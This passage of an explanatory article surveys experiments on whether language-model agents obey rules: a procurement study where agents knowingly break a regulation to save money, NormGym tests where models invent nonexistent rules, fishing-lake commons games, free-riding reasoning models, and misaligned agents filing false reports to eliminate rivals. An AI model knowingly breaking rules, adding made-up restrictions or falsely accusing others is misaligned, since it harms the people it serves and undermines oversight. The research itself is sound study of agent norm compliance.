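However, a third of these trials used the optional wording, and an agent that ignores an optional rule has arguably broken nothing. With the command alone, the models' averages range from 77 to 100 per cent, a gap of 23 points instead of 46. The larger gap therefore reflects how models interpret vague or optional rules as well as how readily they break clear ones. A company can remove much of the difference by writing a plain command, without changing its model.

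### How a small fine can lower compliance

Adding the small fine to the command lowered average compliance from 98 to 84 per cent. Most of the drop came from three models, above all Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100 to 34 per cent and returned to 100 under the large fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, in which parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine. A fine can make a prohibited act seem permitted for a price, which was low in this case.

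A simpler explanation could account for at least part of the drop. The agent also learned from the note about the small fine that an audit was unlikely. An agent that knows only that the law requires something may reasonably expect a worse penalty than a small chance of losing $2,400. After reading the note, the agent may have lowered its estimate of the penalty without changing its attitude to the rule. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the size of the fine and the chance of an audit always rose together.

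The small fine had the opposite effect on compliance with the optional rule, raising it from 15 to 34 per cent. Presumably the agents had assumed there would be no penalty for ignoring an optional rule.

Okamoto and colleagues also replaced the word "fine" with words that sound more like a price. With the medium fine, Gemini's compliance was 64 per cent when the word was "fine" and 28 per cent when it was "charge". This is weak evidence that price-like wording reduces compliance, because compliance was 60 per cent for "surcharge", which sounds just as commercial, and each figure comes from only about 25 trials.

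### Managers, budgets and deadlines

Other experiments kept the informational wording and added a message from someone in the company. The table again averages the twelve models.

| Added message | No fine | Small fine |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 70 | 45 |
| **Employee mentions a tight budget** | 51 | 25 |
| **Manager authorises any supplier** | 17 | 25 |
| **Board makes saving money the priority** | 5 | 5 |
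| **Employee needs the toner quickly** | 11 | 1 |
| **Another office broke the rule and escaped an audit** | 52 | 30 |
| **Another office broke the rule and had to pay a fine** | 92 | 80 |
| **Another office complied and passed an audit** | 91 | 71 |

The manager promised to handle any questions about compliance, which removed the agent's responsibility and its reason to pay more. The board went further. Its policy told departments to treat fines as a cost and to choose the cheaper option when the expected fine was smaller than the extra price of complying. When the fine was small, an agent that bought the cheap toner was therefore following the board's policy.

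Under the large fine, however, the board's own test favours the certified supplier, because the expected fine exceeds the saving if the chance of an audit is above one in three. Five of the models still complied in at most 4 per cent of trials. They seem to have acted on the general message that money came first and ignored the calculation the board had asked for.

The request for quick delivery had the strongest effect of all the employee's messages, and Okamoto and colleagues conclude that deadlines are a weakness all twelve models share. But this message also named both certified suppliers and called their delivery times too long. To avoid breaking the rule, the agent had to recommend a supplier the employee had just rejected or recommend none. Okamoto and colleagues exclude answers that name no supplier from the compliance rates. They point out that an agent that gives such an answer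 hasn't complied either, so the reported rates are an upper bound. But it hasn't broken the rule, because it hasn't recommended an uncertified supplier. Passing the question to the legal department might well be the best answer here.

A stricter instruction, which also required Penny to follow all laws "regardless of user request", raised average compliance under the deadline and the small fine from 1 to 25 per cent. Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time, but no other model exceeded 45 per cent. Directly reminding agents of the rule after they had broken it worked better. In follow-up conversations without a deadline or the stricter instruction, an employee objected that the regulation required a certified supplier. With every model, the agents that had broken the rule then switched in at least two-thirds of trials. A neutral request to double-check the answer worked less often.

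### Did the agents consider it harmless?

The agents usually knew that they were going against the rule. In 96 per cent of the 6,743 choices that Okamoto and colleagues count as violations, the agent's explanation mentioned the regulation, the audit or the fine. Most of these agents openly broke the rule, whereas Alcaraz's tram created its own exception. Some conceded that a certified supplier was technically necessary, while others argued that the company would save money even if it paid the fine.

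The study can't show whether the agents thought the violation was harmless. Okamoto and colleagues sorted the explanations by whether the agent mentioned the rule and whether it treated the rule as a constraint, but they had no category for harm. An agent that calls an audit unlikely is talking about the risk of getting caught, whereas Musk defended the rolling stop by saying that nobody was in the way. An agent's explanation may also differ from what led to its choice.

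The other 4 per cent are harder to catch, because the agent recommended the cheap supplier without mentioning the rule. Models that broke the rule less often were no less likely to leave it out of their explanations when they did break it. Mistral Small and Llama 4 Maverick complied about equally often in the main experiment, but Mistral left the rule out of 7.4 per cent of its explanations for violations and Llama out of 1.6 per cent.

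### From a regulation to a shared resource

The toner study tests whether agents obey a regulation when nobody else needs the toner. A violation doesn't take another agent's turn, and its benefit doesn't depend on how many others do the same. On a shared server, an agent that jumps the queue delays a particular agent, and if every agent jumps the queue, nobody gains. The study's percentages therefore don't predict how often the same models would jump a queue. The models might do it less often because it harms an identifiable agent, or more often because they are competing.

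Some effects probably run in the same direction for agents. An agent with an urgent job is in a similar position to Penny with an urgent order. An instruction that agents "should normally" wait for their turn invites exceptions, unlike "never send a request outside your turn". If a cluster's operator announces a small penalty for exceeding a quota and says that checks are rare, some agents may conclude that they can use extra capacity as long as they accept the penalty.

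### When others get away with it

The messages about the other office are most relevant to shared resources, because agents sharing a resource can often see what the others do. Two of these messages reported the same violation with different outcomes. Under the small fine, average compliance rose from 45 to 80 per cent when the other office had paid a fine, but fell to 30 per cent when it had escaped an audit and saved money. The violation alone therefore can't explain why compliance rose in one case and fell in the other.

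The rise was much larger than the fall, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the office had paid $4,800, twice the small fine in Penny's instructions, and the message added that the legal department wanted people to keep the case in mind. The fall was statistically significant for only two models, Nemotron 3 Super and Grok 4.1 Fast. With no fine, news that competitors had started to require certified suppliers also raised average compliance, from 69 to 80 per cent.

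Peers may also influence agents outside simulations. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes an OpenAI agent that justified continuing a cyberattack by noting that its peers were taking part, though he considers it unclear how strongly such behaviour spreads.

An invented example shows why group size matters. Suppose ten agents see another agent jump a queue without a penalty, and each becomes 5 percentage points more likely to do it once itself. The first violation then causes half a violation on average, which causes a quarter, and so on, for a total of two violations. With 18 agents watching, the total is ten. With 20 or more, each violation causes at least one other on average, and queue-jumping can spread through the whole group. A visible sanction has the opposite effect on the agents who see it.

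### A rule that nobody states

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the second cause of violations. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, shown as a grid from above. It has to reach a target and then leave. Between 6 and 10 agents are present at a time, and one hidden rule applies to all of them. An agent that breaks the rule can still make its move, but it is then marked with a red cross for one step. The simulator imposes every sanction, so the test does not cover punishment by other agents.

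The 50 possible rules fall into four families.

| Family | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | 12 | leave only through the left door |
| **Procedure** | 11 | move only on even-numbered turns |
| **Queueing** | 16 | queue in a zigzag that starts to the right |
| **Allocation** | 11 | no more than one agent in a marked zone |

Li and colleagues deliberately made the rules arbitrary so that a model can't succeed by relying on ordinary manners. Some still resemble real rules for shared resources, such as capacity limits or a fixed order for filling seats.

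The learning phase lasts 200 steps and always takes place in the café. At each step, the model sees a picture and a list of positions, and chooses to move or wait. It also writes down its best guess at the rule and how confident it is. The other agents are scripted programs, and at least one of them ignores the rule so that the model can observe violations.

After 200 steps, the model can no longer change its guess. It then takes three tests in the café, with new starting positions and goals, and three in a different place. The shortest route always breaks the rule. The model succeeds only if it reaches both goals within 100 steps without breaking the rule. The score requires both because an agent that never moves breaks few rules, and a planner that ignores the rule finishes every task.

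An agent loses 20 points for a violation, as many as it earns for reaching both goals, and only 0.1 points for each step. Unlike Penny, which could save $2,400 by breaking a rule, an agent that knows this rule has no reason to break it to save time, so failures are easier to attribute to ignorance.

The table shows the percentage of successful tests in the café.

| | Access | Procedure | Queueing | Allocation | All |
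|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule** | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| **Best human attempt** | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule removed about five-sixths of its failures, so most of them came from not knowing the rule. In the remaining cases, the model nearly always finished the task but broke a rule it had been told, presumably because it misapplied the rule. The 90.7 per cent figure may also depend on the scoring. In the toner study, when breaking the rule saved money, agents often broke it even after being told about it.

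Claude Opus 5 did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on queues and worse on allocation. Each model went through only one learning phase per rule, and all the tests for that rule used the same guess. The 11-point gap between them is therefore based on 50 learning phases per model and may partly be chance. Both did only slightly worse in unfamiliar places, scoring 51.3 and 40.7 per cent.

The human figure counts the best attempt at each rule, not the average. Fifty people each tried two of 25 randomly selected rules, which gave about four attempts per rule, and somebody succeeded on 22 of the 25 rules, or 88 per cent. Li and colleagues counted the best attempt because they wanted to check that people could solve the tests. If every attempt had a 41 per cent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88 per cent of the time, so the average person may be no better at these tests than GPT-5.6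 Sol.

### Learning mostly from one's own violations

Li and colleagues had a language model compare each written guess with the true rule. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after their permitted moves. Among the stronger models, most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, although the agents kept breaking the rule after that.

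Permitted moves can reveal a lot about a rule. Six of the access rules concern the café's left, bottom and right doors. For each door, one rule requires everyone to use it and another forbids anyone to use it. Suppose the newcomer knows that one of the six applies. If somebody leaves through the left door without a red cross, three of the six remain possible. If somebody else then leaves safely through the bottom door, the only remaining possibility is that nobody may use the right door, so the newcomer has learned the rule without breaking it. If it had instead left through the right door and received a red cross, three rules would still be possible. The real test is harder because the newcomer doesn't have the list.

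In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of someone from another group. The simulator marks every violation with a red cross, so one such move without a cross was enough to disprove the belief. Other agents made 173 of these unmarked moves, but the model kept its belief until it received a sanction itself. Even if the simulator marked only one violation in 50, the chance of 173 violations in a row going unmarked would be about 3 per cent.

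Li and colleagues conclude that the models make poor use of evidence from other agents. The test's design may explain part of the difference. The model's written memory covers the last ten steps and up to five earlier violations, all of them its own. Another agent's violation appears as a red cross in a single picture and leaves no trace unless the model mentions it in its notes. The model also has a record of why it made its own move, but has to infer another agent's move from a list of positions.

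The toner study gives this explanation some support, since its agents responded strongly when they could read a sentence saying that another office had been fined. It would be easy to list every agent's sanctions in the models' memory in NormGym and test whether they learn more from others. The result would show how much of the weakness lies in the models.

The measurement also understates how useful permitted moves are. If 100 permitted moves together provide as much information as one sanction, each changes the guess very little. A small average change after each permitted move can still add up, although this doesn't explain the run with 173 ignored moves.

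An agent that learns mainly from its own violations harms others while it learns. In a real queue, for example, it would have to push in front of somebody to find out where the queue starts. Most people in the human test said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

### Rules that don't exist

The stronger models also invented rules. Claude Opus 5 often ended the learning phase with a list of four or more rules, although only one was in force. Forty-three per cent of the rules it wrote down had no basis in the hidden rule or the instructions, and another 29 per cent repeated the instructions. In one café with a bent queue, it correctly described how to join the queue and move forward, but it also invented a required exit route and several areas to avoid.

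Obeying an invented ban never counts as a violation, but it can cause detours and pointless waiting. It can also keep an agent from finding the real rule. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of them. On one of the other two, which banned the bottom door, it mistook the pauses for queueing and giving right-of-way.

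### What training and penalties changed

Li and colleagues tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. The best training combined two exercises. In one, the model chose a permitted and efficient next move, and in the other, it judged whether another agent's move broke the rule. Its average score on new examples of these exercises rose from 39.7 to 70.2 per cent. In the full test, its success rate rose only from zero to 13.7 per cent, or 7 of 51 runs.

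One reason is probably that each exercise covers a single moment, while the full test requires a whole trip without a violation. A model that avoids violations on 95 per cent of its steps completes a 30-step trip without one only 21 per cent of the time. In the café, the model must also form its own guess about the rule and revise it, with no list to choose from. A separate exercise rewarded it for picking the right rule from a list. This raised its accuracy on that exercise from 16.6 to 47.0 per cent, but its success in the full test rose to only 3.9 per cent. After every kind of training, the model's guesses barely changed when other agents received sanctions. A larger model might benefit more, but Li and colleagues didn't train one.

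They also trained simpler programs by trial and error, one for each rule, over a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one type of program reached every goal in the café, but did so without a violation in only 6.7 per cent of tests. With the penalties, that figure rose to 8.0 per cent, while the share of goals it reached fell from 100 to 10.7 per cent. The program now waited on more than half of its steps, and in about a fifth of the tests it did nothing but wait. It had apparently learned that moving was dangerous without learning which moves to avoid. Extra rewards for each step towards the goal raised the share of goals it reached to 39.0 per cent, but it still reached them without a violation in only 8.7 per cent of tests.

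## Harvest limits, punishment and reporting among language-model agents

In NormGym, the simulator detected every violation and marked the offender. Agents that share a fish stock, a budget or a pool of storage seldom have such automatic detection, so they may have to watch and punish each other. They can also do lasting damage. An overload in Mori and Johnson's capacity game spoils only one round, but overfishing a lake leaves fewer fish to breed. Economists call this kind of shared resource a common pool, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one user takes is gone for the others.

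### A lake with room for one violation

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, put five language-model agents beside a simulated lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month, the remaining fish double, up to that maximum. If *S* is the stock at the start of a month and *H* the total catch, the next month starts with a stock of

min(100, 2(*S* − *H*))

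The stock doesn't shrink as long as the agents catch no more than half of it. From a full lake they can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each.

Suppose the agents agree on a limit of 9 tons each, which leaves a margin of 5 tons, but one agent takes 12. The total catch is 48 tons. The remaining 52 tons double to more than the lake can hold, so the lake is full again next month. This is a locally safe violation, since the agent gains 3 tons with no visible harm. The table shows what happens to the stock when others copy it.

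| Agents taking 12 tons | Total catch | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 48 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **2** | 51 | 98 | 94 | 86 | 70 | 38 |
| **3** | 54 | 92 | 76 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **5** | 60 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two violators, the agents exceed the sustainable catch by one ton, and the lake is empty after six months. The shortfall more than doubles every month because the missing fish don't breed. In month 3 the lake still looks almost full. By month 4, returning to the agreed 9 tons each would no longer save it, because the total catch of 45 tons would be more than half of the 86 tons left in the lake.

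Over a year, each agent catches 108 tons if everyone complies. A single violator catches 144 tons, but two violators catch about 69 each before the fish run out, so each gains only if the other complies. Two agents on a rota also lose out if they both take the same free unit out of turn, but only for one round.

### Ostrom on monitoring and graduated sanctions

The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this kind of ruin the tragedy of the commons in 1968. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had avoided it, and described the principles they shared in *Governing the Commons* (1990). *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) names three of these principles: monitoring, graduated sanctions and collective choice, which means that the people who must follow the rules help make them.

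A graduated sanction starts small and grows with each repeated violation. At the lake, an agent might lose 1 ton of fish for its first excess catch and 5 tons for its second, and a third might bring a month-long fishing ban. A small first penalty makes sense because a first violation does little harm and may be a mistake. But it doesn't deter anyone by itself, since an agent that gains 3 tons and loses 1 is still 2 tons ahead. It serves as a warning that catches are being monitored and that the next penalty will be larger.

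Monitoring matters because a fine of 10 tons makes a 3-ton violation unprofitable only if the other agents notice it more than 30 per cent of the time. The communities Ostrom studied combined small penalties with monitoring by neighbours.

### GovSim, a lake without penalties

Piatti and colleagues' simulation, GovSim, had no penalties. The agents chose their catches privately, then saw what everyone had taken and discussed it. A run lasted up to 12 simulated months. Besides the fishing lake, GovSim had two versions with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river.

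Most of the models available in early 2024 used up the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best and sustained the resource for the full year in 53 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo with 40 per cent. These models are now several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Communication reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

The agents also did better when, before each harvest, they read a sentence that in effect asked them to imagine that everyone did the same. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after a theory of moral thinking. However, the wording given in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) also includes the largest catch the stock can sustain. The agents no longer had to work out this limit, so part of the improvement may have come from being given the number rather than from moral reasoning.

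Piatti and colleagues also tested how a greedy newcomer affects an established group. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a way of sharing. Then a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and no knowledge of what had happened before. The number of runs that lasted the year fell from 8 in 15 (53 per cent) to 5 in 15 (33 per cent), which could easily be chance. The catches also became much less equal, which is better evidence that the newcomer did damage. In one of the runs that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first and reduced it after the others had talked to it.

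### Agents that punish, copy and vote

Gupta and colleagues, whose study appeared at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents, gave their agents more ways to influence each other. Ten agents share a lake, and each round has four steps:

1. Each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Its catch is proportional to its effort and to the stock. It has to eat a fixed amount, and it starves if its savings fall below zero.
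2. It sees the efforts and earnings of some other agents and may punish one of them, which reduces that agent's savings.
3. It revises its own strategy and proposes a policy for the community, both in ordinary language.
4. The agents vote on the proposals, and the winning one becomes part of everyone's instructions.

The language-model agents read what others did and earned and can draw their own conclusions, so copying successful neighbours isn't a separate step. They also have to find out for themselves how their effort affects future catches, whereas GovSim's agents were told.

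The lake can hold 300 fish, and the stock regrows fastest when the lake is half full. At that level, it can supply 45 fish a round, or 4.5 per agent, at the higher growth rate of 0.6, and 1.5 per agent at the lower rate of 0.2. Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds in each condition. A run ended early if the stock collapsed or any agent starved.

In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50 rounds and did significantly better than every other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30. One reason may be that DeepSeek-R1's agents reduced their effort sooner. In the example policies that Gupta and colleagues print, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o started by recommending full effort. By round 10, DeepSeek-R1's agents recommended 0.6, while GPT-4o's recommended 0.9 and didn't reach 0.6 until round 30.

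In the poor lake, the larger models lasted longer when their agents started with an unselfish strategy, such as preserving the lake for future generations. The smaller models failed early whatever strategy their agents started with. An unselfish start could even do harm in the rich lake, where agents running on smaller models sometimes caught too little and starved even though fish were plentiful.

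Gupta and colleagues then tested three of the models with parts of the system removed. Groups that could neither see their neighbours' success nor vote lasted 16.2 rounds on average, against an overall average of 21.0. Groups that could see their neighbours' success but not vote lasted only 17.6, perhaps because the neighbour who does best in the short run is often the one overfishing. Groups that could vote but not see others' success lasted 27.1 rounds. Voting alone didn't help GPT-4o, however, whose groups averaged only 16.7.

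None of these comparisons tests punishment on its own. Gupta and colleagues did, but with simple rule-based programs instead of language models. The programs preserved the lake for longer when they could punish overfishing. The paper describes punishment as causing a loss to the punisher, but its table of settings puts that loss at zero. If the loss was also zero for the language-model agents, the experiment left out the hardest part of peer enforcement, which is that everyone benefits from a punishment but only the punisher loses by it.

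### Do reasoning models free-ride?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents must give up their own tokens to punish others. They contribute to a common pool instead of taking from it, but they face a similar temptation to gain at the group's expense. Each of seven agents gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally. Before contributing, each agent chooses between two groups. Only one group lets its members spend a token to deduct 3 tokens from another member or give that member 1.

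If all seven are in the same group, an agent gets back only 1.6/7 of each token it contributes, or about 0.23. Contributing all 20 costs it 15.4 tokens but leaves the group 12 tokens better off. A free-rider, which contributes little or nothing and still takes its share, keeps up to 15.4 tokens that it would have lost by contributing fully. If each of the six others spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, which is more than it gained. But each of the six would prefer to leave the punishing to the others.

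The table shows some of the results over 15 rounds. A free-rider here is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
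| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |

The o1 and o3-mini models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. As a group they contributed less than the others, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring cooperation. That conclusion is fair, but the stronger claim that reasoning makes models free-ride and avoid sanctions fits only o1-mini and, less clearly, o1-preview. Contrary to that claim, o3-mini with medium effort always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode, and the model's average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high effort each come from a single run, so they are weak evidence for either view.

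The models also punished less than people do. In the human experiment that this one copied, participants punished 1.66 times for every reward. No model punished more often than it rewarded, and GPT-4o never punished. Llama's agents contributed as much as people did, while using rewards almost exclusively. It isn't clear whether rewards would sustain contributions in a group with a determined free-rider, because these groups had none.

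Punishment may not help even when agents use it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that costly punishment slightly reduced contributions at every model size tested, whereas it sustains contributions among people. Agents that contributed more also attracted more punishment. Punishing higher contributors gives no agent a reason to contribute, so who gets punished matters at least as much as how large the penalty is.

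### Reporting a rival to get rid of it

Agents can also report what they see and leave the punishing to a central system. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, ICML 2026) studies what happens when some of the reporters are dishonest. It uses three simulations: marketing agents compete for the votes of 64 simulated users, chatbots compete in pairs to give the better answer, and fishing agents share a lake. The agents receive a list of norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising or a duty to fish sustainably, and can report any other agent in each of 15 rounds.

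Half the agents are well-behaved and half are misaligned, meaning that they don't act as their designers or operators should want. Ye and Steinhardt trained some of the misaligned agents on examples of bad advice and insecure computer code, unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fish. They gave the others instructions that ranged from winning at all costs to openly using reports as a weapon.

Under the simplest design, any report permanently removed the accused agent. The misaligned agents, which had been trained on bad advice, broke the norms more often than the well-behaved ones. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the misaligned agents also filed many false reports, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor. As a result, the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as misaligned ones.

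Marketing agents have an incentive to file false reports against each other. Sixteen of them share 64 votes, an average of 4 each. If one disappears, the average for the rest rises to 4.27. The gain is small, but an agent loses nothing by filing a false report and can file another next round.

At the lake, the same agents reported mostly real violations. An agent that overfishes takes fish from everybody, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the real offender. This result is encouraging for common pools, but it depends on the agents thinking about their interests. Agents told to win aggressively filed false reports at the lake too, and within three rounds they had most of the group removed, including many agents given the same instruction.

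### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five designs:

- **Naive:** every report removes the accused.
- **Checked:** a small language model acts as judge. It reads what the accused did in the last three rounds and removes it only for a clear violation.
- **Backfire:** the same judge decides, and if it rejects the report, the reporter is removed instead.
- **RepVote:** each agent has a reputation for accurate reporting. The judge looks at a case only when the reputations of those who reported it add up to a threshold.
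- **EscRepVote:** this works like RepVote, but each further false report costs more reputation than the last.

An agent's reputation under EscRepVote is

*ρ* = (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

where *v* is the number of its reports that the judge accepted, *f* is the number the judge rejected, and *k* sets how heavily rejections count. RepVote replaces the last term with *f*. Every agent starts at 2/3, which is also the threshold, so one report from a newcomer is enough to get a hearing. The table compares the two formulas with *k* = 3.

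| Reports so far | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **1 rejected** | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| **3 accepted, 3 rejected** | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| **10 accepted, 10 rejected** | 0.52 | 0.07 |

Under RepVote, an agent can hide false reports among true ones and keep a reputation of about one half indefinitely. Under EscRepVote, the same agent loses nearly all its influence. An honest agent can recover from a mistake, but it needs six accepted reports to get back to a reputation of 2/3 after one rejection, and 18 after two.

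Ye and Steinhardt scored each design by comparing how fast it removed agents that broke the norms with how fast it removed agents that never did. Removing agents at random scores 1, and higher is better. The first three columns below are for misaligned agents trained on bad advice and insecure code. The last column gives each design's lowest score across all 12 combinations of simulation and type of misaligned agent.

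| | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| **Checked** | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| **Backfire** | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| **RepVote** | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| **EscRepVote** | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Backfire did far better when agents had explicit instructions to abuse the system, with 6.83 against 1.83 for chatbots. Those agents filed so many false reports that Backfire removed them for that alone. With subtler opponents, Backfire could do worse than chance. Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote to a designer who doesn't know which kind of opponent to expect, and the results support that recommendation.

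Backfire's weakness is that it treats an honest mistake like a lie. Suppose a well-behaved agent files one true report in every round, and the judge wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them. The chance that none of its reports is rejected in 15 rounds is 0.95¹⁵, or 46 per cent. An agent that understood this would stop reporting, and the system would lose its most reliable reporters.

Better enforcement doesn't necessarily require more computing. EscRepVote used less of the judge's computing than Checked in 8 of the 12 combinations, because it ignores agents with a record of false reports. At the lake, however, it used more in three of four cases, by up to 40 per cent.

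Ye and Steinhardt measured which agents each design removed, but not whether the remaining agents behaved better or whether the fish survived. They also acknowledge that a clever opponent could try to deceive the judge. The penalties are graduated only for false reports, so an agent that overfishes once is permanently removed if the judge confirms the case. This is much harsher than the practice Ostrom described.

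### What happens when nobody enforces the rule

Agents would need less enforcement if they kept to a limit after punishment stopped. In Gupta and colleagues' test with rule-based programs, cooperation declined quickly and the stock ran down faster once punishment ended at step 15. This was almost inevitable, because the programs copy whatever earns more, and overfishing earns more when there are no penalties. A language-model agent might keep to the limit out of habit, or because the agreed policy is still in its instructions.

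*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this with language models, although it studies traffic rules instead of catch limits. In its simulated town, a fire breaks out in a café, and agents can escape faster by crossing at a red light. Agents running on GPT-4o broke the rule at 81 per cent of opportunities when no officers were nearby. When traffic officers at two other junctions told agents to wait, the agents there obeyed 94 per cent of the time, but those at the café exit, which had no officer, crossed on red as often as before.

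The next day, with the fire out, agents walking to work through the same junction broke the rule 4 to 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 to 8 per cent in the version that never had officers. Yehia and colleagues conclude that the effects of authority don't persist. The comparison can't really show this, because nobody had a reason to cross on red on the second day, so a lasting effect would have had little to prevent. The paper is also inconsistent, because its review of earlier work describes deterrence as outlasting the officers.

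The first day is more informative. While the fire was still burning, the violation rate rose with distance from an officer, from 5 per cent within three tiles to 65 per cent beyond twelve. This suggests the agents were responding to nearby officers and hadn't become more law-abiding in general. A proper test would start a second fire after the officers had left and compare those agents with a group that had never met an officer.

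### Laws that the software carries out

The designer of a computer system can often make it impossible to take more than the limit, whereas at a real lake somebody has to catch the overfisher. The closest experiment to this is *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), which extends GovSim so that agents write laws as short programs. A law can cap catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel an agent. If a majority votes for a law, the software applies it in every later round.

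Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish a round. In an abundant lake, which could supply 50, letting the agents make laws raised the number of runs in which nobody starved from 21 of 40 to 30 of 40. The difference may be due to chance, since it isn't significant after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. In a lake that shrank until it could supply only 28 of the 35 units the agents needed, laws made almost no difference, and the agents succeeded in 1 run of 40. They succeeded in 11 when they could reason for longer, which is further evidence against the idea that reasoning is bad for cooperation. Starting with a reserve of 100 units also led to 11 successes, ten of them with all five agents still in the group.

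The agents passed 35 per cent of proposed catch caps, but only 1.6 per cent of proposed laws whose preview named an agent that the law would expel. Rehm then varied when one expulsion law would take effect. It won 8 per cent of votes when it would expel a named agent immediately, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. A group that wants to be able to expel offenders should therefore probably agree on the penalty before anyone has offended.

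### Penalties compared with hard limits

Rehm didn't compare caps with fines directly, so this comparison rests on how each works. In the first lake, with five agents and an agreed limit of 9 tons, penalties need witnesses, a judge and somebody willing to punish. A hard cap on each catch needs none of these, and it makes false accusations pointless because nobody can exceed it. But a cap works only where every catch passes through a point that the designer controls, as in a computing cluster but not in open water.

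A cap can also be too high, so that the fish run out even if every agent obeys it. Suppose a disease reduces the stock to 86 tons and the cap is 9 tons per agent. Five agents that each take the full 9 tons every month will empty the lake within five months. If the cap were 9 per cent of the stock per agent, the limit would fall with the stock. Five agents taking their full share would leave 55 per cent of the fish, which would double to 110 per cent of the previous stock, and the lake would recover.

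A hard cap can stop an agent from taking the 12 tons it needs this month to avoid starving, even though the lake has 5 tons to spare. Under a fine, the agent could take the fish and pay. Under Ye and Steinhardt's bans, it could take the fish once at most, unless the judge accepted its excuse. The software in Rehm's experiment partly fixes this problem by raising any cap low enough to force an agent into poverty.

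A judge that accepts excuses must be able to tell good ones from bad. The agents in *PAVE* ask whether breaking the rule is necessary, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether there is a legal alternative. This let them jaywalk to escape a fire but still wait when they were only late. When other pedestrians jaywalked, late commuters followed them 4 per cent of the time when they had to pass this test, and 39 per cent when Yehia and colleagues removed that requirement. But these agents judged their own cases honestly. A misaligned agent would claim to be starving every month, so a judge would also have to check its savings.

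A designer could also combine the two methods by setting a hard limit on the total catch and using penalties to control individual catches. The software would never let the agents together take more than half the stock, but one agent could still take 12 tons in an emergency and explain itself afterwards. If two agents tried this in the same month, the requests would add up to 51 tons, one more than the limit. The software should take that ton from the agents that requested more than 9, so that those that kept to 9 don't lose any of their catch.
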